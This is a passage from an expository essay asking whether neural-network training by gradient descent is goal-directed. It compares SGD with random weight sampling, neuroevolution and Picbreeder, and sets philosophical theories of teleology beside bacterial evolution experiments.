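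The theorem compares representations only among networks whose outputs already match, apart from the difference in how they receive the data, and it concerns the minimum of an approximate loss. Ziyin and Chuang write that SGD finds only the aligned solutions, but their proof doesn't follow the training process, and they leave proving that SGD converges to those solutions as a possible next step. They report that experiments have confirmed the alignment in deep linear networks. The alignment would also make all the trainable layers of a network alike, but this fails in real networks, since Kornblith and colleagues could tell the layers of their image classifiers apart.

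## Networks found by random sampling or evolution instead of gradient descent

In Ziyin and Chuang's idealised networks, separate runs agree because of how SGD selects among equally good solutions. Researchers can test whether this holds for ordinary networks by keeping the architecture and data the same but finding the weights without gradient descent. If the resulting networks learn the same functions, the convergence comes mainly from the architecture and data. Researchers have tried finding weights by random guessing and by mutation and selection.

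### Guessing weights

Random guessing works well on the two-weight network. Suppose we draw *u* and *v* at random between −2 and 2 and keep the pair only if *uv* is between 0.9 and 1.1. About one guess in 29 passes, and every network that passes outputs roughly *x*. These networks compute roughly the same function, even though no training process guided them, because only one function solves the task.

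A real training set allows many more. A network that labels 10,000 images correctly could still give any label to a new one, so guessing leads to agreement only if random weights favour some functions over others. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by comparing two probabilities for each function that fits the training data. One is the share of SGD runs that end at that function. The other is the share of random weight settings that produce it, counting only settings that fit the training data:

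P(f | fits) = P(f) / P(fits)

Suppose 10 in a billion random networks fit the data, of which 8 compute function *f*, 1 computes *g*, and 1 computes some other function. A random network that fits the data then has a 0.8 probability of computing *f*.

In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images. They trained it a million times from random weights and stopped each run when the network labelled every training image correctly. They defined the network's function as its labels for 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions were possible. Random guessing could not find weights that fit all 10,000 training images, so they estimated the second probability with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide.

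The two methods favoured the same functions. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other versions of gradient descent, and with networks that classified clothing images or film reviews. They concluded that the preference for functions that generalise well is mostly present before training, and that the choice of training method has a smaller effect. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports a similar result from an earlier version of the comparison, on small logical functions.

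The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks. Mingard and colleagues also found that some test images were much harder than others and that mistakes on different images were roughly independent, so the probability of a function is close to the product of 100 probabilities, one per image. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same images will agree on which functions are likely, even if they have little else in common.

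### Does SGD do better than guessing?

In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested Guess and Check, a method that draws random weights and keeps the network only if it labels every training example correctly. They reported that these networks did about as well on new images as SGD-trained networks with a similar loss. They explained this with the **volume hypothesis**, which holds that solutions that generalise well take up much more of weight space than those that don't.

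Guess and Check works only on tiny problems. With two possible labels, randomly chosen labels would all be correct for 16 images about once in 65,000 tries, and for 32 images about once in 4 billion.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. They repeated it with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 networks from each method.

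| Method | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 82.8% |
| SGD from the starting weights Chiang's team used | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Chiang's team had started SGD from unusually large weights. Large weights produce extreme scores, so the loss is close to zero once the network labels the training examples correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes and SGD stops early. The size of the weights doesn't affect Guess and Check, because in these networks multiplying a whole layer by a positive constant doesn't change which label scores highest.

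Peleg and Hein also continued training guessed networks with SGD, which improved their accuracy in almost every case. SGD must therefore reach only a small part of the networks that fit the training images. Making the networks wider helped SGD but not guessing, so the benefit of width comes from SGD. Adding layers made guessing worse and did not change how well SGD did, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

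Whether randomly sampled networks generalise also depends on the architecture. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), random networks of the usual designs compute simple functions, so the ones that fit the training data tend to generalise. Chiang's result still held with a different loss, but it failed with an architecture designed not to favour simple functions.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that these studies disagree because they used different amounts of data. They studied binary networks, a simplified kind, and used a method from physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This fits the gaps of more than 13 points that Peleg and Hein found with 16 images and about 0.3 points that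 Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000, although those two experiments also differed in other ways.

### Mutation as a form of gradient descent

Neuroevolution finds a network's weights by random mutation and selection, so it looks like a very different method. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that its simplest form is nearly the same thing. Their procedure repeats three steps:

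1. Add a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Calculate the change in the loss, ΔU.
3. Keep the mutation if the loss didn't rise. If it rose, keep the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise restore the old weights.

The number β determines how strict the selection is. As mutations become very small, the weights change at each step by

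−(βσ²/2) × gradient + random noise

This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus noise. If the procedure never accepts an increase in the loss, the average step still points in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, but its length is about 0.4σ regardless of the size of the gradient.

At (2, 0.1) in the two-weight network, gradient descent changes *v* twenty times as fast as *u*. Mutation gives the same ratio on average. With σ = 0.01 and mutations that raise the loss rejected, the average change per attempted mutation is about 0.0002 for *u* and 0.0040 for *v*. Any single accepted mutation changes each weight by around 0.01 in a mostly random direction, but the movements perpendicular to the gradient cancel out on average, leaving a net movement downhill.

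Whitelam and colleagues' simulations showed the same match with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks. If this form of evolution ends up where gradient descent does, that is weak evidence about the architecture, because the two processes are so similar. If something stopped the weights from growing without limit, a very long run with a fixed β would also become a kind of random sampling, visiting weights in proportion to e^(−βU), where U is the loss.

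The procedure leaves out much of natural selection. It follows a single network, so there is no population in which variants compete, spread or recombine. Its mutations are always tiny and never add or remove a unit, whereas a biological mutation can duplicate or delete a whole gene. It also evaluates every mutation by the same fixed loss, while an organism's chances depend on an environment that changes and contains other organisms. Whitelam and colleagues say that their result doesn't extend to methods with interacting populations or changing network structure.

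### Evolution strategies on language models

**Evolution strategies** do use a population, but only briefly. The method keeps one central set of weights *w*, makes *N* noisy copies, scores each copy, and moves the centre towards the copies that did well:

w ← w + ( α / (Nσ) ) · Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

where α is the step size, εᵢ is the noise added to copy *i* before scaling by σ, and Fᵢ is the copy's score. The method then discards the copies and makes new ones, so no copy has descendants of its own.

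In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation enough to do this with models that have a billion weights, by using noise with a simpler structure. Their populations exceeded a million copies, while a well-known earlier study had used at most 1,440. They also trained a small language model from scratch using only whole-number arithmetic, which is hard to combine with ordinary gradients. It reached a slightly lower test loss than a Transformer trained with SGD, but the two models had different designs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

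They also proved that the update approaches the ordinary gradient if the noise is small enough relative to the number of weights. In that case, as in Whitelam and colleagues' procedure, large-scale evolution approximates gradient descent but takes more computation.

With a small population, evolution and gradient-based training can give quite different results. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, fine-tuned two language models with about 1 and 1.5 billion weights on four sets of mathematics and reasoning problems. They used either an evolution strategy with a population of 30 copies or GRPO, a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning. The final scores were within about 4 points of each other in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the smaller model on a number puzzle, where evolution reached 15.2% and GRPO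 37.6%.

For the larger model on the number puzzle, evolution moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while evolution changed most of them. Evolution also lowered the model's score on a common-sense test that wasn't part of its training by about 10% from its best value, while the GRPO model's score stayed steady.

The two methods started from the same weights and reached similar scores on the new task, but the finished models behaved differently outside that task. Random noise may explain much of this difference. With only 30 copies, the average contains a lot of noise in directions that don't affect the task, and this noise builds up over hundreds of steps. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger population would reduce the variance.

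### A chemical classifier trained both ways

Tkachenko, Mognetti and Maslov (2025), in *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks*, ran both methods many times on the same problem. They simulated a mixture of molecules that bind in pairs. The binding strengths act as weights, the amounts of six input molecules are the input, and the output is the unbound share of each of three output molecules. The task was to identify which of three chemical cocktails had been added to the mixture, despite random variation in the amounts.

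In the evolutionary version, each round made several mutated variants and kept the best one. In the gradient version, a computer calculated how to adjust the binding strengths. The researchers ran each method 20 times on the same three cocktails:

| | Gradient descent | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with identical networks | None | None |
| Strong links that recurred across runs | 5 | 2 |
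| Concentration of the hidden molecules | At its upper limit in every run | Varied, and never at its limit |
| Performance | Slightly better | Nearly the same |

Both methods reached similar performance across runs, but gradient descent produced more consistent structure. Even so, its runs shared only a few strong links out of 90 possible pairs.

Tkachenko and colleagues compare the evolutionary runs to sampling at a higher temperature, which means more random movement. This fits Whitelam and colleagues' equation, in which mutation adds noise to the downhill movement. The lower repeatability may therefore come from the noise rather than from anything else about selection. The study used only simulations and proposes an experiment with real DNA.

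### Searching for activations instead of weights

In *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, Vegesna and Dahal (2025) used evolution to search for representations directly. For each training image, they mutated the activations in the middle of an untrained network and kept the ones that led to the right label. They then trained a deeper network by gradient descent to produce these activations from the images. It classified 88.3% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 89.1% for ordinary SGD.

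On CIFAR-100, Vegesna and Dahal measured the **cosine distance** between the activations that evolution had found and those of an SGD-trained network. Cosine distance is 0 for lists of numbers that point the same way, 1 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposites. It was close to 1 in all three layers they compared, and they concluded that SGD reaches quite different representations.

The measurement can't support this conclusion, because it compares units by their arbitrary position in the layer. Networks A and B in the earlier table of representations differ only in the order of their units, but their cosine distance is about 1 when brightness and redness are measured from their averages. Two ordinary SGD runs with different seeds could give a similar result. A fair test would first match up the units, or use a score that ignores their order, and then compare the result with that for two SGD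 runs.

### Pictures bred by people

The most striking case of networks that compute the same function with different internal structure comes from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016. Visitors saw small pictures, chose the ones they liked, and received mutated versions to choose from again. They could also publish a picture for others to continue from. A small neural network drew each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its position. Mutations changed the network's weights and added units and connections, so the networks grew over generations.

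One lineage produced a network that draws a skull. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) converted it into an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same function, then trained another network with SGD to draw the same skull. The picture shows a network's output for every possible input, so the SGD-trained network computes the same function too. Each hidden unit also produces a picture, so the researchers could see how each network built up the image.

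The bred network's units mostly showed recognisable parts and symmetries, while the SGD network's units showed disorganised patchworks. Changing one particular weight in the bred network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, but similar changes to the SGD network tend to distort the image without any clear pattern. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's arrangement a **fractured entangled representation**, because it splits one idea into separate pieces and mixes unrelated ideas. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

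This is not a clean comparison between evolution and gradient descent, because several other things changed at the same time:

- **People did the selecting.** They had no fixed target, and a network whose mutations produced interesting new pictures was more likely to have descendants. This favours well-organised insides, whereas SGD had only to match the pixels.
- **The bred network grew.** It began small, and each new part built on one that already worked. The SGD network had a fixed design from the start.
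- **Each network draws a single picture.** It doesn't have to handle new inputs, so the result may not carry over to networks that learn from millions of examples.

Kumar and colleagues expect that evolution towards one fixed target would also produce fractured representations, and that some other way of using SGD might avoid them. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which evolution failed to reproduce known Picbreeder images when those images were the target, whereas gradient descent on a fixed network reproduced them well.

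Earle and colleagues repeated the Picbreeder experiment with **vision-language models**, which take both images and text as input, in place of the human visitors. Ten copies working in parallel each chose among 15 pictures at a time for 20 generations, then published one picture with a title. The researchers judged the human collection to be more varied and evocative. On one measure of visual variety, the models' collection scored 0.614 in the standard setup, compared with 0.612 for a collection made by choosing at random. Giving the models up to a thousand different personalities raised their score to 0.665.

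People and models both bred a picture of a car, by different routes. The human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while the models' lineage went through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. This is equifinality in von Bertalanffy's sense, though it is only one pair, chosen as an illustration. The experiment doesn't test Kumar and colleagues' claim about the networks' internals, because Earle and colleagues set out to recreate the conditions of Picbreeder, not the quality of its representations.

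Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the internal differences between bred and SGD-trained networks have practical consequences. They repeatedly fine-tuned both kinds on part of a picture, first towards an altered version and then back to the original, and measured the damage to the rest of the picture. The bred networks forgot substantially less. Lehman and Stanley also worked on the Kumar study, so this isn't an independent check.

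They argue that well-organised networks are rare among all the networks that solve a given task. If so, guessing weights would usually produce fractured networks too, and the SGD network's disorder would be little evidence about SGD in particular. They also trained new networks by gradient descent with an extra loss that rewarded copying the well-organised networks' representations, and these networks also forgot less. Gradient descent can therefore move a network towards this kind of organisation when the loss rewards it, but not when the loss only rewards matching the picture.

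## Whether reaching one outcome from many starting points makes a process goal-directed

Even if every training run of every network ended with the same loss, the same answers and the same units, gradient descent might not have a goal. A ball released from anywhere on the rim of a bowl ends up at the bottom, including when someone nudges it on the way down, but it doesn't seem to have a goal.

Nagel raised this example against his own theory. According to *Teleology and function in non-living nature* (Babcock, 2023), philosophers sometimes call this the problem of vacuousness. Bedau makes the same point by comparing a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum coming to rest. It is easy to tell that the woodpecker has a goal and the pendulum does not, but hard to say what the difference is.

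The ball is a particular problem for the claim that gradient descent is goal-directed, because people often explain gradient descent as a ball rolling downhill. Kellogg (2021) writes that most computer science students learn the method through metaphor. The comparison is also nearly exact. With very small steps, the weights move like a ball on a shallow surface coated in honey, where the height of the surface is the loss. The honey keeps the ball from building up speed, so its velocity depends only on the slope beneath it. Anyone who says that training has a goal and the ball doesn't must therefore identify a difference between them.

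### Nagel's independent controls

Nagel's answer was to require that the variables that bring a system back to its goal be independent of each other, so that the value of one doesn't fix the value of another. The kidneys could remove water at any rate while the muscles released it at any rate, so a body needs some arrangement of parts to make the two balance. In a pendulum, the force pulling the weight back follows directly from how far the weight has swung, so nothing has to coordinate them. Babcock's example is a torpedo with several jets that can act separately, unlike a ball, which has no such parts.

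Whether gradient descent passes this test depends on how one describes it. Described mathematically, it fails, because the current weights and the data determine the correction to each weight, just as the pendulum's position determines the force on it. Described as a program running on a computer, it probably passes, because one piece of code calculates the slopes and another changes the weights, and a programmer can disconnect them or reverse the direction of the steps. An engineer can similarly disconnect the governor that regulates an engine's speed, and Nagel counted the governor as goal-directed.

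The biologist Ernst Mayr similarly distinguished processes that an internal program controls from those that only follow natural laws, such as a rock falling down a well. Training literally has a program, so it would seem to belong in the same category as organisms.

McShea objects that there is no principled way to draw such lines, since a governor obeys natural laws too. Nagel himself conceded that people before Newton might reasonably have counted a pendulum as goal-directed. Babcock takes this further by imagining that scientists discover a law that predicts, almost perfectly, how microbes move toward food. The microbes would seem more mechanical, but they would behave as before, so the discovery couldn't have removed their goal. Likewise, we can't conclude that training has no goal just because the rule for gradient descent fits on one line.

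Describing gradient descent as minimising a loss doesn't show that it has a goal, either. Patrick Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* discusses Nagel's argument that physicists can state classical mechanics in terms of goals, using principles on which a moving object takes the path that makes some quantity as small as possible, or at least stationary. These principles accurately describe a thrown stone, but nobody concludes that the stone has a goal.

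### Is the loss a field?

McShea accepts the conclusion Nagel wanted to avoid, that the ball is goal-directed, though only to a very low degree. For him, the important question is what guides it. Babcock and McShea (2021) argue in *An externalist teleology* that guidance always comes from a **field**, a larger physical structure that surrounds the thing it guides. Young sunflowers turn from east to west during the day, but they stop in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp. The plant's own mechanisms do the turning, but only the light determines the direction. A billiard ball struck by another has no field in this sense, because a single push can't correct later errors.

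In training, the mechanism that changes the weights is also separate from what guides the changes. The code that adjusts the weights is the same for every task and doesn't specify which weights are good. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the data and the loss determined how the weights changed, and plain SGD fitted random labels first, then the correct labels once the researchers supplied them.

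The loss over a fixed dataset resembles a field in two ways. It has a value at every point in weight space, so the weights normally have a slope to follow wherever they are. It also stays the same during the run, and McShea requires a field to be stable for much longer than the guided thing takes to move. Random batches make the slope vary from step to step, but the average over batches at any point doesn't change.

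But Babcock and McShea also insist that fields are physical, not metaphorical. The sound of a ship fills the water whether or not a torpedo is there to detect it. Nothing comparable fills weight space, because the computer calculates the slope only at the points the run reaches. McShea also excludes trends that come from mathematics alone, such as variation that rises because it started at zero and can't be negative. A loss surface, considered only as a function, seems to fall under the same exclusion.

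The stored data and the computer that reads them are a better candidate for the field because they are physical. It is less clear that they surround the weights, but Babcock and McShea use "field" broadly. One of their fields consists of the laws, conventions and expectations involved in paying for a pack of gum. If that counts, a computer system that holds 300 billion tokens of text and a program for scoring predictions can probably count as a field for 14 million weights.

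Field theory's criteria are broad enough that much simpler programs would also qualify as goal-directed. One example is a program that sorts a list by swapping neighbouring items until none are out of order. It produces the same sorted list whatever order the items start in, and it recovers if someone shuffles them partway through. Field theory can therefore count gradient descent as goal-directed, but that doesn't distinguish it from a simple sorting program.

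### Attractors and autonomy

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, identifies a goal with a kind of attractor, a set of states that a system moves toward from the surrounding states. This explains both plasticity and persistence, because the system reaches the attractor from any starting point in the surrounding region and returns to it after any disturbance that leaves the system within that region.

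A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl has also reached an attractor, so Heylighen requires a goal-directed system's attractor to be far from equilibrium. The ball stays there without any supply of energy, but a body keeps its water content steady only while it has food and its organs work. Heylighen also requires the system to have some autonomy.

Gradient descent does badly on both requirements. A finished run stops because the slope of the loss is close to zero, like a ball at rest. Training uses electricity, but the weights stay unchanged on the disk after someone switches the computer off. The process also does nothing to keep itself going, and people choose the data, the loss and when to stop.

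How much this matters depends on what autonomy involves. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground goals in how organisms maintain themselves. This would exclude training, but also the homing torpedo, the example that first made plasticity seem like a mark of goals. If autonomy requires only something weaker that a torpedo has, such as steering without help once launched, a training run would probably have it too.

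Bedau instead looks to value for the difference. This seems to fit the woodpecker's case, since grubs are good for it. A low loss is good for the people who want to use the network, but it's hard to see how it's good for the network or the training process. If value is what matters, the goal may belong to the people who set up the training.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an **optimizing system** as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting states, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. Flint wanted a definition that doesn't depend on deciding what has a mind or who benefits.

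His first example is gradient descent. A program finds the square root of two by starting from a guess *x* and reducing (*x*² − 2)² in small steps. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the remaining steps still lead to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if their data were changed like this.

The basin has limits, although Flint writes that the first guess can be any number. With his step size of 0.001, the program reaches 1.414 from any positive guess below about 15.9. A small negative guess leads to −1.414, and a guess of zero never moves. Above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last, so the numbers grow without limit. The program is therefore persistent only if the disturbance isn't too large.

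Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimizing system, but a weak one. He compares it with a ball in a valley with a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone puts a barrier in the way, the ball alone stops there, but the robot can lift it over. Two of the properties he uses to compare systems help to place gradient descent:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand. Training can recover from changes to any of millions of weights, but usually not from a change to a crucial line of its code.
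- **Retargetability** is whether a tiny physical change can give the system a different target. Changing the stored labels in a computer's memory does this for training, but no tiny change will generally make a ball settle somewhere else in its valley.

Retargetability, meaning that someone can choose the target, is the clearest difference between gradient descent and the ball. It distinguishes them without relying on autonomy or on a distinction between laws and mechanisms, but it doesn't show that gradient descent has a goal of its own.

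The main objection to Flint's definition is that it requires the target set to be small compared with the basin but doesn't say how small. Using the ratio of their sizes gives odd results. A marble that settles within a millimetre of the centre of a bowl 20 centimetres wide has ended up in about one ten-thousandth of the bowl's area, as seen from above. If random networks label images no better than coin tosses, about one in 8,000 will label 13 images correctly. By this measure, the marble has done slightly better than a training run that fits 13 images. The marble's score would also improve if we defined the bottom of the bowl more narrowly, even though the marble would move in the same way.

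Adding irrelevant parts to a system also raises the ratio of basin size to target size. In images of handwritten digits, some edge pixels are always black, so the weights attached to them don't affect the loss. Weight decay still shrinks those weights toward zero from any starting value. Each of these weights enlarges the basin by a larger factor than the target, so the network seems to be a stronger optimizer although it has learned nothing more.

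Another objection is that optimization doesn't need a path. Software can fit a straight line to data by solving an equation directly, while gradient descent approaches the same line in steps. Only gradient descent clearly meets Flint's definition, because it has intermediate states that someone could disturb.

### Measuring a training run

These accounts mostly agree that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and Lee and McShea give formulas for measuring it. Persistence is

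P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where G is the number of moves toward the goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the share of moves that would be toward the goal by chance. Plasticity is

Q = 1/S

where S is the slope of the line on a graph of path length against starting distance. Both are 1 for something that always moves straight to its goal. Their bacteria had a P of about 0.04 over most of the channel and a Q of 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where they placed the goal. The person searching for heat mostly had a higher P, from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances, but a Q of only 0.18.

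In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps always lowers the loss, while a tiny random step lowers it about half the time, so P is 1. The run from (2, 0.1) travels 0.391 units to reach the curve of zero loss, and the nearest point on the curve is 0.389 units from the start. Other runs that start with two positive weights take similarly direct paths, so Q is close to 1.

A ball in a round bowl of honey also moves straight to the bottom and scores 1 on both measures, which is higher than the person's score. Lee and McShea warn against comparing scores from different setups.

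Babcock's account of degrees of goal-directedness gives nearly the opposite ranking. He says that a falling rock has almost no persistence or plasticity because it can hardly leave its path, and that something has more of both the further it can stray and still return. Lee and McShea's formulas would give a rock that falls straight down the maximum score. Before comparing gradient descent with anything else, one would need to decide whether to measure how directly it reaches its goal or how much it can recover from.

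For a real network, the measurement would involve several steps:

1. **Choose the goal and a distance from it.** Separate runs end at different weights, and nobody knows where the nearest good solution is. The simplest choice is to use the loss itself as the distance. The path length is then the sum of all the rises and falls in the loss.
2. **Vary the starting distance.** New seeds won't do this, because untrained language models all start with nearly the same loss. Lee and McShea point out that their plasticity measure doesn't work if all the starting distances are equal. Researchers would need deliberately different starts, such as Liu and colleagues' networks that had memorised random labels.
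3. **Estimate chance at each stage.** Near the end of training, almost any random step raises the loss, so R falls well below a half. Researchers would have to try many random steps of the same length as the real ones.
4. **Check the loss after each step.** A batch can lower its own loss while raising the loss on the rest of the data. Calculating the loss over a whole collection of text after every step would cost far too much, so researchers would have to use a fixed sample.

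If 60% of steps lowered the loss on the sample when chance was 50%, P would be 0.2. Researchers should report P separately for different stages of training, since the step size usually changes and Lee and McShea's method assumes stable conditions.

### Choosing the outcome

The bacteria's plasticity fell from 0.71 to 0.50 when Lee and McShea moved the goal line, although the bacteria had not changed. Naming a different outcome can change the result much more than this. For example, four runs of the two-weight network give these results:

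| Start | End | Stops moving | Outputs *x* | Ends near (1.20, 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1) | (2.06, 0.49) | Yes | Yes | No |
| (1, 0.5) | (1.20, 0.83) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (−1, −0.5) | (−1.20, −0.83) | Yes | Yes | No |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | Yes | No | No |

All four runs, including the one that learned nothing, reach the goal if the goal is to stop moving, but only one does if the goal is a particular pair of weights. Any process will look perfectly plastic, meaning that it reaches the same outcome from every starting point, if the outcome is defined broadly enough. For example, every training run ends with some list of numbers.

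The opposite mistake is to say afterwards that the process was aiming for the exact outcome it reached. *Defining optimization* compares this with the argument that one can make any series of choices optimal by inventing preferences to fit it. It doesn't treat this as a serious threat to its definitions, but says that a good definition has to deal with it.

Naming the outcome in advance prevents the second mistake but not the first. Another useful test is to disturb one thing at a time and see what the process restores. Moving the finished weights from (2.06, 0.49) to (1, 1) changes the hidden activation by half, but the loss stays at zero, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the activation back. If a change to the weights instead raises the loss, further training lowers it again. By this test, the loss is a reasonable candidate for the goal of plain gradient descent, and the representation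 isn't.

Whether training is plastic can depend on the training recipe. With weight decay, training also restores the size of the hidden activation, and with Liu and colleagues' three additions to plain SGD, a bad start no longer affected accuracy on new images. Training can therefore be plastic with respect to the loss but not the function, or the function but not the weights. The claim that gradient descent is plastic is incomplete without specifying the outcome and the training recipe.

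## Whether gradient descent passes this test and natural selection fails it

The results on repeated training suggest an argument that would separate gradient descent from natural selection:

1. A process is goal-directed to the extent that it reaches the same outcome from many different starting points.
2. Gradient descent reaches about the same outcome from many different seeds.
3. Natural selection doesn't reach the same outcome from different ancestors.
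4. So gradient descent is goal-directed to a degree that natural selection isn't.

Premise 1 is about degrees, so a defender can grant that the ball in the bowl is slightly goal-directed. But the argument needs the premise to work in both directions, since it counts plasticity in favour of training and a lack of it against selection. According to McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, Sommerhoff and Nagel would allow this because they used plasticity and persistence in a definition with necessary and sufficient conditions. McShea treats the two only as typical behaviours of goal-directed things, so for him a lack of plasticity is some evidence against a goal but doesn't rule one out.

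A defender can strengthen premise 2 by naming the loss as the outcome and holding the training recipe fixed. When Liu and colleagues made three additions to plain SGD, even networks that had memorised random labels recovered full accuracy.

There is also reason to expect natural selection to do worse. Biologists often picture evolution as movement over an **adaptive landscape**, where height is fitness and neighbouring points are genomes one mutation apart. Selection pushes populations uphill, so one on a low peak can't easily cross a valley to reach a higher peak. Draxler and colleagues concluded that the good solutions for a neural network form one connected surface. If both pictures are right, training would end up in one large region, while evolving populations could end up on many separate peaks.

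### Moving bacteria to a new sugar

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995), in *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution*, tested it with a design much like a multi-seed study. Their bacteria came from the long-term evolution experiment, or LTEE, which has followed 12 populations of *E. coli* since 1988. All 12 descend from a single clone and live on a small daily supply of glucose. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, describe the steps:

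1. After 2,000 generations on glucose, the researchers took one clone from each of the 12 populations. By then, each population had its own set of mutations.
2. They founded three new populations from each clone, which makes 36 in all.
3. They replaced the glucose with maltose, a sugar made of two joined glucose units, and let the populations evolve for another 1,000 generations.

Fitness has a concrete meaning in experiments like this. Researchers mix an evolved strain with a reference strain, usually its ancestor, let them compete for a day, and divide one growth rate by the other:

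relative fitness = ln(N₁/N₀) for the evolved strain / ln(N₁/N₀) for the reference strain

where N₀ and N₁ are a strain's numbers at the start and end of the day. If the evolved strain multiplies 200-fold while the reference strain multiplies 100-fold, its relative fitness is about 1.15.

The design separates three influences that an ordinary comparison of seeds mixes together. The final value of a trait in population *j* from founder *i* is

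average + history(i) + chance(i, j)

History is whatever the three populations from one founder share with each other but not with the rest. Chance is whatever differs among those three. Adaptation is the change in the overall average since the start. An invented example with two founders shows how the numbers would look:

| | Founder A | Its three populations at the end | Founder B | Its three populations at the end |
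|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.80 | 1.29, 1.30, 1.31 | 1.20 | 1.29, 1.30, 1.31 |
| Cell size | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 |

Average fitness rises by 0.30 and the gap of 0.40 between the founders disappears, so adaptation has erased the effect of their different histories. Cell size also changes a little, but the size gap between the founders stays the same.

The real bacteria behaved roughly like this. The 12 clones differed greatly in fitness when they were first exposed to maltose, but their descendants quickly converged. In both this experiment and a separate one by Travisano and colleagues, populations in the same environment reached similar fitness regardless of their history and later chance events. Cell size, which was only weakly correlated with fitness, depended more on history.

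In the two-weight network, too, the loss falls to zero from nearly every starting point, but *u*² − *v*² keeps its initial value because the loss doesn't depend on it.

D'Amour and colleagues' experiment with BERT is an even closer match because it has the same nested design. The copies trained from scratch correspond to the 12 lines on glucose, and the repeated fine-tunings of each copy to the replicates on maltose. The fine-tuned models scored nearly the same on the new task but differed widely in how closely they followed gender stereotypes. In both experiments, the quantity that training or selection acts on converged, while another trait still partly reflected where each line started.

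### How far apart the ancestors were

The maltose experiment tested plasticity over a narrow range. All 12 founders descended from one clone that lived only 2,000 generations earlier, and the new sugar was chemically close to the old one.

Smith, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, used a wider range of founders. They took four natural strains of *E. coli* and made three altered versions of each, every one with a single added beneficial mutation. Together with the originals, this gave 16 founders. They called the differences between strains deep history and the added mutations shallow history. They started three populations from each founder on each of four foods, 192 in total, and let them evolve for 2,000 generations.

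Deep history still affected final fitness. On two of the foods, it accounted for more of the final fitness than 2,000 generations of adaptation did. Much of this came from large differences between the strains at the start, but Smith and colleagues found that deep history also affected the change in fitness on three of the four foods.

Versions of the same strain that started out fitter usually gained less fitness (in 15 of 16 comparisons), which is one likely cause of convergence among close relatives. This pattern didn't hold across the four strains. The commentary *Tell Me Where You've Been and I'll Tell You How You'll Evolve* likewise points out that closely related species outside the laboratory adapt in more similar ways than distant ones.

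If the outcome is fitness, premise 3 is therefore roughly false for close relatives and partly true for distant ones. Most multi-seed studies in machine learning resemble the comparison between close relatives, because networks with different seeds start with almost the same function.

### The rail and the tape of life

McShea argues that natural selection is plastic and persistent, and his main example is the white-throated rail. More than 130,000 years ago, rails from Madagascar settled on the island of Aldabra in the Seychelles and lost the ability to fly. The island probably had no predators, so the birds could feed and nest on the ground, and flying may have been a risk, since wind could blow them out to sea. Later the sea covered the island and the flightless birds died out. When the island re-emerged, the same species came back from Madagascar and lost flight again.

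For McShea, the two losses of flight show plasticity in a lineage. They also show persistence, because random variation must often have pushed the birds off this course without stopping them. The island's ecology surrounds the lineage and stays stable for long enough to guide it, as the ship's sound does for the torpedo.

The rail is good evidence that selection can produce the same result again, but weaker evidence of plasticity. Both populations began as the same species on the same island, so they are more like two runs of one network design with different seeds than two torpedoes launched from different sides of a ship. McShea also infers persistence from the outcome, since nobody observed a disturbance and a return. Convergence between distant lineages, such as the repeated evolution of vision and flight, covers a wider range of starting points.

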